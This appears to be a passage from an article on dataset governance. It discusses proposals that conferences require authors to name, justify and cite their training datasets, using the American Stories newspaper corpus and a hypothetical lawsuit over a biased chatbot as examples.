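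Reviewers can also use such advice to question a researcher's choice of data. Peng and colleagues propose that conferences require researchers to name their datasets, justify the choice and certify that they followed the terms of use. A reviewer of a paper on a new chatbot could then ask why the team had trained it on American Stories when the dataset's makers recommended against doing so. The team would have to answer, and might have a good reason, such as careful filtering or the dataset's very small share of the training text. The requirement would not affect companies that release models without publishing a paper.

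Reviewers also need to know which datasets a team used. Peng and colleagues checked how 38 image datasets were managed and found that none had a stable identifier. Only 6 of 60 sampled papers included access information such as a web address. American Stories does have a permanent identifier that papers can cite.

Finally, a written warning can serve as evidence in a later dispute. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on old newspapers, and the chatbot tells a user that the Black residents of a named town are prone to crime. If someone sued, a clear warning in the documentation would help show that the company knew of the risk or should have known. If the newspapers came from American Stories, the company could reply that it had followed the dataset's Hugging Face card, where the same makers proposed pretraining a large language model on the data.
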